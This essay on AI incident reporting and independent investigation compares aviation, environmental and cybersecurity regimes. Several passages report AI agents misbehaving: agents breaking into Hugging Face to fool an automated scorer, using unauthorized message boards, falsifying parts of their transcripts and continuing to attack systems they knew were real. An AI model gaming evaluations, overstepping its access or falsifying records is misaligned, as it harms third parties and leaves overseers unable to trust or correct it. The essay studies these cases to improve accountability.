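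Several proposals for AI cite aviation's reporting system as a model, but it would need large changes. The FAA can give pilots a strong reason to report by letting them keep flying, whereas AI engineers have no license to lose and their employers would pay any fine.

Removing names from reports would also hide identities much less effectively in AI than in aviation. There are many pilots, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual agent could identify its developer. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents. A useful report might have to cover an agent's memory, tools, permissions and messages, and the experts warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

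The exclusions for accidents and crimes would also cause problems in a reporting system for AI incidents. Under the same rules, the system would accept reports of near misses but not of the incident that put the pharmacy customer in hospital for three days. A cautious lawyer might also advise against reporting a break-in by an AI agent, because it resembles a computer crime and NASA forwards reports of crimes with the names attached.

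### The European version

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed safety events, normally within 72 hours. It generally bars governments from taking action over an unintended violation that they know about only from the report, except under criminal law. It also bars employers from punishing staff for what they report, a protection the American system doesn't offer.

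In a "just culture", people aren't punished for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience. *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, as kept by the United Kingdom after it left the EU, removes this protection for wilful misconduct and for serious disregard of an obvious risk. It also requires each organization to adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting its staff.

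A European Commission review found that the regulation had led to more reports and more complete ones, but that organizations had difficulty putting just culture into practice. That isn't surprising, since a manager has to decide whether a mistake was honest and may share the blame for it. Even so, protection from punishment by an employer is probably more useful to an engineer at an AI company than a waived fine.

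### What polluters confess to

Environmental law offers better evidence on companies, because the company reports its own violation and receives the discount. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly (now within 21 days) and correct them. The EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was if the company found it through a regular audit and meets the other conditions, and cuts that part by 75 percent if the company found it some other way. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and it doesn't affect victims' claims.

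In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations reported under this policy with those the EPA found itself. They concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to be a failure to file paperwork than an illegal emission.

Violations that companies report to the EPA themselves look minor compared with those its inspectors find. This is partly because the EPA's rules deny the penalty discount for self-reporting to companies with seriously harmful violations. Inspectors also presumably concentrate on serious cases. But companies may also be reporting violations that cost them little and hiding expensive ones, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

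Inspections seem to strongly encourage self-reporting. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's result that a discount works only when people expect a larger sanction for staying silent. The finding isn't conclusive, because inspectors visit facilities they already suspect, and those facilities have more to confess.

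Sarah Stafford found something similar for hazardous waste in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007). Facilities that were inspected often were more likely to disclose violations, and those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later. A company could therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one. Toffel and Short (2011) also found that regulators inspected disclosers less, but the disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved, so on average they seem to have deserved fewer inspections.

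AI developers face no comparable government inspections, such as reviews of their test logs, so a developer could ignore a discount like the EPA's with little risk. The EPA's experience suggests that the developer would mostly report late forms and minor lapses.

### How lawyers keep findings off paper

Existing US law gives companies some protection. Communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice are privileged, so an opponent in court can't demand them. A related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. If a company's lawyer hires the technical experts who investigate an incident, one of these rules may protect their findings.

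Capital One, a US bank, tried to withhold an investigation report from customers who sued it after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. The court decided that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit, because Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for this kind of work and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

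Company lawyers have a reason to share reports with fewer people, or not to have them written. *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Daniel Woods and colleagues, documents both practices, drawing on 69 interviews with people who work on responses to cyberattacks. Lawyers directing an investigation often told the technical experts not to write down steps for fixing the problem and not to produce a formal report. They also restricted access to any documents that did exist, and their contracts and communication rules slowed the response.

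In a companion article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods describe lawyers who kept forensic experts from talking directly to the company's own security staff. The staff might therefore have had to prevent the next attack without knowing exactly how the last one worked. Interviews can't show how common this is, and experts who dislike working under lawyers may have been keen to be interviewed. But there is good reason to think the practice is widespread, because the lawyers' advice makes sense for each client.

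The same arrangement is likely after AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group for leading AI developers, expects legal teams to help lead the response and says outside lawyers and forensic consultants may assist. Privilege also interferes with reporting laws, because a developer that has to explain an incident to a regulator can't do it well if its lawyers have made sure nobody wrote the explanation down.

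Privilege is worse for victims than a rule against using reports as evidence. Such a rule lets a company give a regulator a full account, which it would have to keep to itself if it relied on privilege.

### What the AI proposals protect

Two American bills proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits if they met conditions other than reporting harm. One of them, the RISE Act, was introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI tool to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish technical documentation about the model, including its known failures, and keep it up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection.

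A duty to publish newly discovered failures would help other users. But if a model misreads a drug dose and puts a patient in hospital, no one would learn of her case from a general warning that the model sometimes misreads doses. The patient could sue her doctor but not the developer, which has the logs. The bill wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot, because the customer used it without a professional in between.

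The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. A certified developer could then have used the certificate as a defense against claims for injury or property damage. This would have rewarded a company for passing an assessment before the harm, but the defense would have been the same whether the company later reported the harm or hid it.

Other proposals do reward reporting. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reporting, alongside rules on which data developers must preserve. A pilot makes sense because nobody has tested any of the five protections on AI developers, but its results will depend heavily on which protections it offers.

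*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it also suggests having developers pay a deposit when they join, which they would get back gradually if they participate in good faith. The deposit would work like a small penalty for concealment, but only if someone discovered the concealment.

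Trout and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose severe incidents publicly, as they already disclose important cyberattacks to investors, and letting them report other incidents anonymously to a database modeled on NASA's aviation safety database. Aviation already works in a similar way, and the arrangement avoids offering anonymity to a company that has seriously hurt someone.

Companies also worry that sharing information with competitors could violate antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would keep this fear from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. The bill would not take anything from victims.

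### An industry system without legal protection

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses.

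According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify the affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and describe their repairs within 90 days. A member couldn't excuse itself by saying it had thought the environment was simulated, as happened in several of that summer's break-ins.

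These duties are stricter than those any US state imposes for these incidents, and unlike the state laws, they give priority to the victim.

SAFE, however, offers little legal protection to those who report. Axios reported that it had no formal safe harbor. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example and promises confidentiality and a focus on learning over blame, but it leaves existing legal duties unchanged. A private group can't offer much more, because it can't waive a government's fine, and even if it promises not to publish a report, a court can order it to produce its files.

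Members would also have to preserve prompts, credentials and detailed records of what the agent did. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand those records. That is good for victims, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to oppose joining.

An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The named contributors to the draft were Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Most of them would probably read more reports about runaway agents than they would write, so their enthusiasm isn't a good guide to how the leading model developers will behave.

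The draft was still open for comments in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Nobody seems to have announced its adoption or any added legal protection since.

### The case against immunity

Giving a company immunity from victims' claims when it reports harm leaves the victims to bear the loss and weakens the company's reason to be careful. Suppose the lender could cancel all claims against it by reporting, at a cost of 0.5 in staff time. As before, there is a 0.3 chance that its model is faulty, an audit costs 0.5, and repairing the model before it refuses anyone costs 4.

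| What the lender does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Audits early and repairs any fault | 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 |
| Audits late and reports any harm | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| Never looks | 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 |

With immunity, a lender loses only slightly more by reporting a fault in its model than by not knowing about it, but it still loses far more by preventing the fault. The applicants lose 10 whenever the model is faulty and receive nothing from a lender that reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues for liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, as a backstop to other rules for developers.

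Supporters of safe harbors rightly reply that a law can protect the report and still let people sue over the underlying facts. Congress did this for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under that law, nobody can use a required report, or any document created solely to prepare it, in court. The company's other records remain available to people who sue.

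### Testing the reply on the lender

Suppose the lender's model misread some applicants' monthly income as annual and wrongly refused 4,000 people, who lost an average of $2,500 each. An engineer finds the error, and the lender explains it to the regulator in a two-page report. A law like the 2022 act protects the report.

If one of the applicants sues, she can't get the report, but she can demand the application data, the model's logs and the code. Her lawyer can also ask the engineer under oath whether the model misread monthly incomes, and the engineer has to answer truthfully. Her legal claim is as strong as it was before the lender reported anything.

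In practice the reply is weaker. The applicant may need an expert to find what the report explains in a paragraph. If the expert costs $50,000, she can't afford one to recover a loss of $2,500, although 4,000 applicants suing together could. The reply therefore works best for large losses and group lawsuits, and only if the lender has kept its logs.

The report may also be the best evidence of when the lender knew about the error. Knowledge matters in many lawsuits, especially where a jury can award punitive damages. The applicant can try to prove the lender's knowledge from internal messages and testimony, but its lawyers may have discouraged people from writing such messages.

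The word "solely" creates a similar problem. If the engineer writes a memo to help her colleagues repair the model, the memo isn't protected, even if she later copies it into the report. A careful lawyer would tell her to skip the memo and write only the report. Hospitals have had this kind of dispute under a 2005 law that protects the safety reports they share with outside experts. In 2014, Kentucky's highest court refused to let a hospital use that law to withhold the kind of incident report the state already required it to keep.

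A legislature could deal with much of this by separating the facts in the report from the opinions. The lender would have to record which model it used, what went wrong, when it happened, when the lender found out and whom it affected, and anyone who sues could still obtain that record. The law would protect the engineers' opinions about who was at fault and what the company should change.

The hardest problem is that most of the 4,000 applicants don't know they have a claim. If the lender has to tell them, the cost of reporting rises back above 10, and the penalty for concealment has to exceed 40. If it doesn't have to tell them, reporting is cheap mainly because the applicants don't sue. Protecting the report can't solve this, because most of the money the lender saves by reporting confidentially is money it would otherwise owe the applicants.

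Reports of near misses are easier to protect, since nobody has yet been hurt. If OpenAI had filed a protected report on the warning signs it saw before the Hugging Face attack, no victim would have lost a claim. The attorneys general couldn't have quoted the report against the company, but they could still have used the logs and questioned the staff.

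## Independent investigation of incidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents, is the usual model for an independent investigator of AI incidents. The companies it investigates don't control it, and it can't fine them. Under US law, people who sue over an aircraft crash can use the facts that NTSB investigators gathered, but not the investigators' conclusions.

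### How the NTSB investigated a missing panel

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff. The plane landed safely, and a few people had minor injuries. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records. It must also report certain less serious events, such as a fire in flight. Both reporting requirements apply whether or not the airline has determined the cause.

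The NTSB then invites organizations whose products or staff were involved to join the investigation as parties. In this case the parties included the airline, Boeing and the company that built the fuselage. Parties send engineers, who work in groups under NTSB staff, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the final report.

Within about a month, investigators found that four bolts had been missing. Boeing workers had opened the panel in the factory in September 2023 without documenting the work, and Boeing had overwritten the security video. In March 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing still hadn't named the workers on the team responsible for the panel. Boeing supplied the names that day. In June, a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation, so the NTSB cut off the company's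 access to investigative information and said it would subpoena the records it needed.

The board published its conclusions in June 2025. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, criticized the FAA, and made recommendations to both.

### Why companies cooperate

A party to an NTSB investigation learns early what went wrong with its product and can argue its side before the board decides. The investigators don't fine it, and nobody can use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages. These features encourage cooperation, while the duty to notify, the subpoena power, and the right to inspect property and records make refusal very difficult. Boeing had strong reasons to remain a party, but the NTSB still needed public pressure to get the names.

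The rule that keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits gives companies only narrow protection. It covers only the board's conclusions and doesn't apply to criminal cases. If an accident looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI can take over the investigation. Similar rules for AI incidents could make companies wary of talking to investigators after an AI agent breaks into a computer system.

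The party system also gives influence to companies that have money at stake, while victims' families can't be parties. A 2000 RAND study of the NTSB warned about these conflicts of interest and recommended using more outside experts. An AI investigator would probably depend on developers even more, because few outsiders have worked with the most advanced models.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

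The United States has tried a weaker version of the NTSB for computer security. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its part-time members came from government and from technology and security companies. It had no subpoena power, so it could only ask companies for evidence.

Voluntary cooperation was enough in at least one case. In 2023, Chinese hackers got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft cooperated with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of the attack. Microsoft admitted this to the board in November 2023 but didn't correct its public statement until the following March, after repeated questions. Refusing to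 cooperate would have been awkward for Microsoft because it sells a lot of software to the government. A developer with few government contracts would have less to lose by refusing.

The board's industry members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because the companies compete. The board also avoided the awkward subject of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies. Biden had ordered the board to begin with that attack, but it studied a different software flaw and never reported on SolarWinds.

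In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. The administration didn't need Congress's permission, because no law had created the board. The NTSB has a firmer legal basis, but that protects the agency better than its members, and Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025.

### Six days at OpenAI

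After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two worked for the evaluator METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorized message boards, which had begun in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The researchers therefore couldn't examine why the warnings in May hadn't reached the company's leaders or whether OpenAI could have recognized the attack sooner, which are the questions an inquiry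 into disclosure would have to begin with.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the one about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The answer was useful, though it could shift some of the blame to the test's designers. By the designers' own estimate, about 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

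The researchers took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra time helped them correct a mistake. Until the third visit, they had thought the name of a leading agent referred to a phase of a project.

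They also checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message board activity. Most of the transcripts were incomplete, though, and agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, about 7 percent. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

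Three people could not have read all the transcripts. If the average transcript had 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and 1,300 would take about 65 working years. The researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. A future investigator should at least repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

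### Was the inquiry independent?

Wijk and colleagues say the inquiry set an "excellent precedent" and that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. They have some evidence for this. Early accounts said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

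Critics objected that the team was too small, the visits too short and the questions too narrow. They also argued that an inquiry shouldn't be called independent if the company under investigation chooses the period, supplies the evidence and can delete parts of the report. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but it let the researchers describe the terms they worked under and say whether important information was missing. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30.

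The critics' concern about independence is largely right, and the researchers provide the best evidence for it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who rely on developers to invite them back can't be as blunt as those with the legal power to compel evidence.

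OpenAI had promised an outside assessment only of its models' behavior, and it wrote the 37-page report on its own conduct itself. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI conceded in that report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said it had improved its monitoring. OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

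A month earlier, METR had asked for much more than it got, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has since promised METR better terms for an inquiry into Anthropic's own four break-ins.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |
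| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week | Transcripts from inside and outside the incident period |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models involved | All of them | Not the main one | Not specified |
| Searching the training data | Yes | Out of scope | Not specified |

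Anthropic's record is a good argument for outside review. In July, it attributed its first three break-ins mainly to operational failures and said its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of this account, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what they believed. Anthropic corrected its own mistake, but another developer might have left the milder account uncorrected.

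### The proposals so far

Few proposals would create an investigator with the NTSB's powers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, comes closest. It recommends common federal standards for incident reports, which each industry's agencies would adapt, and suggests an independent agency to investigate. GovAI's 2026 recommendations concentrate on reporting and on the data developers must keep, which would help an investigator but not supply one. METR's proposal is more detailed about access, but it depends on developers' agreement.

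The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on advanced AI in Congress, doesn't create a body to investigate incidents such as OpenAI's breakout. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, said the breakout was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

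According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see their unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a developer manages catastrophic risks adequately. It could presumably investigate incidents as part of that work, but it would have no duty to establish the cause or publish it.

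Two other efforts are at an early stage. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal in November that could revive the idea behind the Cyber Safety Review Board. In December, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies over hacks during testing (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but its members gain from embarrassing witnesses in public, so companies have little reason to volunteer information.

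### Which incidents to investigate

An investigator can't study every bad answer from a chatbot, so someone has to choose which incidents to investigate. A law that refers only to "critical" incidents invites years of argument about which ones qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on cyber incidents, the government still hadn't settled which ones companies must report.

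The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles California's but counts any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's does. But the bill, like California's law, doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could still dispute whether the term applies.

An observable event, such as a break-in by an agent, should trigger an investigation, just as it should trigger a duty to report. In less clear cases, the investigator could rank incidents by severity. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this, and in 25 of them the agent did both.

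Such a scale would miss the lender's faulty model, which stays within its instructions and conceals nothing. The investigator should therefore also be free to open a case in response to a pattern of complaints. Neither the developer nor a government department should be able to veto that choice, or the investigator might never investigate an incident comparable to SolarWinds.

### Who appoints and pays

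If developers choose and pay their investigators, the investigators have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this problem by barring an auditor and the developer that hires it from having a financial interest in each other, though the developer can pay for the audit. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and prove their independence from the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year.

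These rules wouldn't remove the pressure. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years would need a verifier. A verifier with five such clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. It would be better for a public body to assign investigators and pay them from a tax or from a levy on all large developers.

The best candidates to investigate incidents may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Recusal rules help, as they did in the Microsoft review, and so does paying enough to hire permanent staff.

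### How long to keep the evidence

After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, investigators lost the cockpit recording because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring recorders that keep 25 hours. Investigators of AI incidents could easily lose evidence in the same way, because developers may take months to notice an incident, and the relevant records may be gone by then.

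Under a 30-day limit, the transcripts of the Medicare breach and the false police tip would have been deleted before either company noticed the incidents. The EU's AI Act will generally require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months would still have been too short for Anthropic's fourth break-in, which the company found after about seven. Two years seems a reasonable minimum for keeping transcripts of tests that could reach outside systems. Storage costs money, but these transcripts rarely contain customers' private conversations.

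Keeping all customer conversations for years, however, would create a large collection of private information that hackers or lawyers could obtain. A company could delete conversations on its normal schedule but preserve the relevant ones as soon as it receives a complaint about an injury. This would have preserved the log of the conversation that put the pharmacy's customer in hospital, if she had complained within thirty days.

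Besides the log, an investigator may need the version of the model that caused the harm, its instructions and a copy of the test environment. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect an inquiry into the cause. Because agents can falsify records, developers should also store a copy of the logs where the agents can't reach it.

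### Models, staff and trade secrets

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but an investigator needs to rerun the model under altered conditions to find out why it behaved as it did. Anthropic did this with its own models and found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. An outside investigator could run such tests on the developer's premises, with no internet connection.

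Staff need permission to speak to investigators and protection if their account differs from their employer's. Anthropic has promised METR that permission. At OpenAI, the researchers asked to speak to people who were investigating the attack, so they mainly heard from those helping with the company's response. An official investigator should be able to choose witnesses and interview them without a manager present.

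Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, since a full explanation of a model's behavior may reveal how its developer trained it. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

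The developer shouldn't make the final decision about what stays confidential, because it can call embarrassing facts trade secrets. The US National Transportation Safety Board can publish a trade secret if this is necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to comment. An agency that investigates AI incidents could have the same power, subject to a quick appeal to a judge. Security flaws should stay confidential until the people at risk have had time to fix them.

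### Publication and follow-up

A company that can block publication strongly influences an inquiry even if it never uses that power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review was critical. The reviewers expect different terms in the future.

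An investigator should also publish early. The NTSB took almost 13 months to finish its report on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. In that time, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation. But the NTSB issues urgent recommendations before its final report, and six weeks after the collision it called for restrictions on a nearby helicopter route.

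The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, so it has to keep arguing for them. Its final report on the collision made 50. The House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026) said a new bill addressed all of them. The NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that the bill wouldn't implement many of them, including one to require a collision-warning technology. After several weeks of meetings, the committees revised the bill with the NTSB's help. If the board had been disbanded after publishing its report, as a temporary commission usually is, nobody with the same authority could have contradicted the committees.

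The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but private companies have no such duty, so they can ignore the recommendations more easily. In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit where drivers could use their driver-assistance systems. In February 2020, the NTSB's chair complained that Tesla still hadn't replied after 881 days. A law on AI investigations should require developers to say publicly, by a fixed date, whether they accept each recommendation and why.

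### One body for developers and deployers

The NTSB regularly examines an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator in the same case, and it has also investigated AI. After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB examined the software, the distracted person in the driver's seat, Uber's safety management and the state's oversight. It found problems with all four, most of which an investigation limited to the software would have missed.

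Investigations of police use of AI also need to cover both the developer and the police. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed. Facial recognition software had matched his old driver's license photo to a blurry security image, and police then showed his photo in a lineup to someone who hadn't seen the theft in person. An investigator could use the developer's records to explain the bad match, but would need police records to explain why it led to an arrest.

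A single body would have trouble investigating incidents involving local police, though. The relevant records may belong to an active criminal case, and a state might resist a federal inquiry into its officers. Confidentiality could also hurt defendants. Evidence that a facial recognition match was unreliable has to reach the defendant before trial, even if the investigator normally keeps what companies tell it confidential.

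Investigating incidents in hospitals would bring different difficulties. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed it at Michigan's university hospital. An investigator would need doctors to judge which warnings could have helped, patients' records, and results from other hospitals to tell whether the fault was local.

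England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has some of these powers. It can require hospitals to provide information, and the law restricts whom it can share witnesses' accounts with. In 2025, however, the government said it would move the body into the regulator that inspects hospitals, which could make staff less willing to talk.

The best arrangement is probably a small central investigator for AI that works with specialists in each field. It would have the power to get evidence from developers and deployers. A hospital or police investigator would lead most local cases and call in the central team when the cause might lie in a model that others also use. CSET's approach could accommodate this.

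The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for states to combine evidence from an AI system's developer with evidence from the organization using it. It would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but still let them regulate the organizations that use AI. A state investigating a wrongful arrest could question its police about the match, but it might have to rely on a federal official or the developer's goodwill to learn whether the same model had failed elsewhere.
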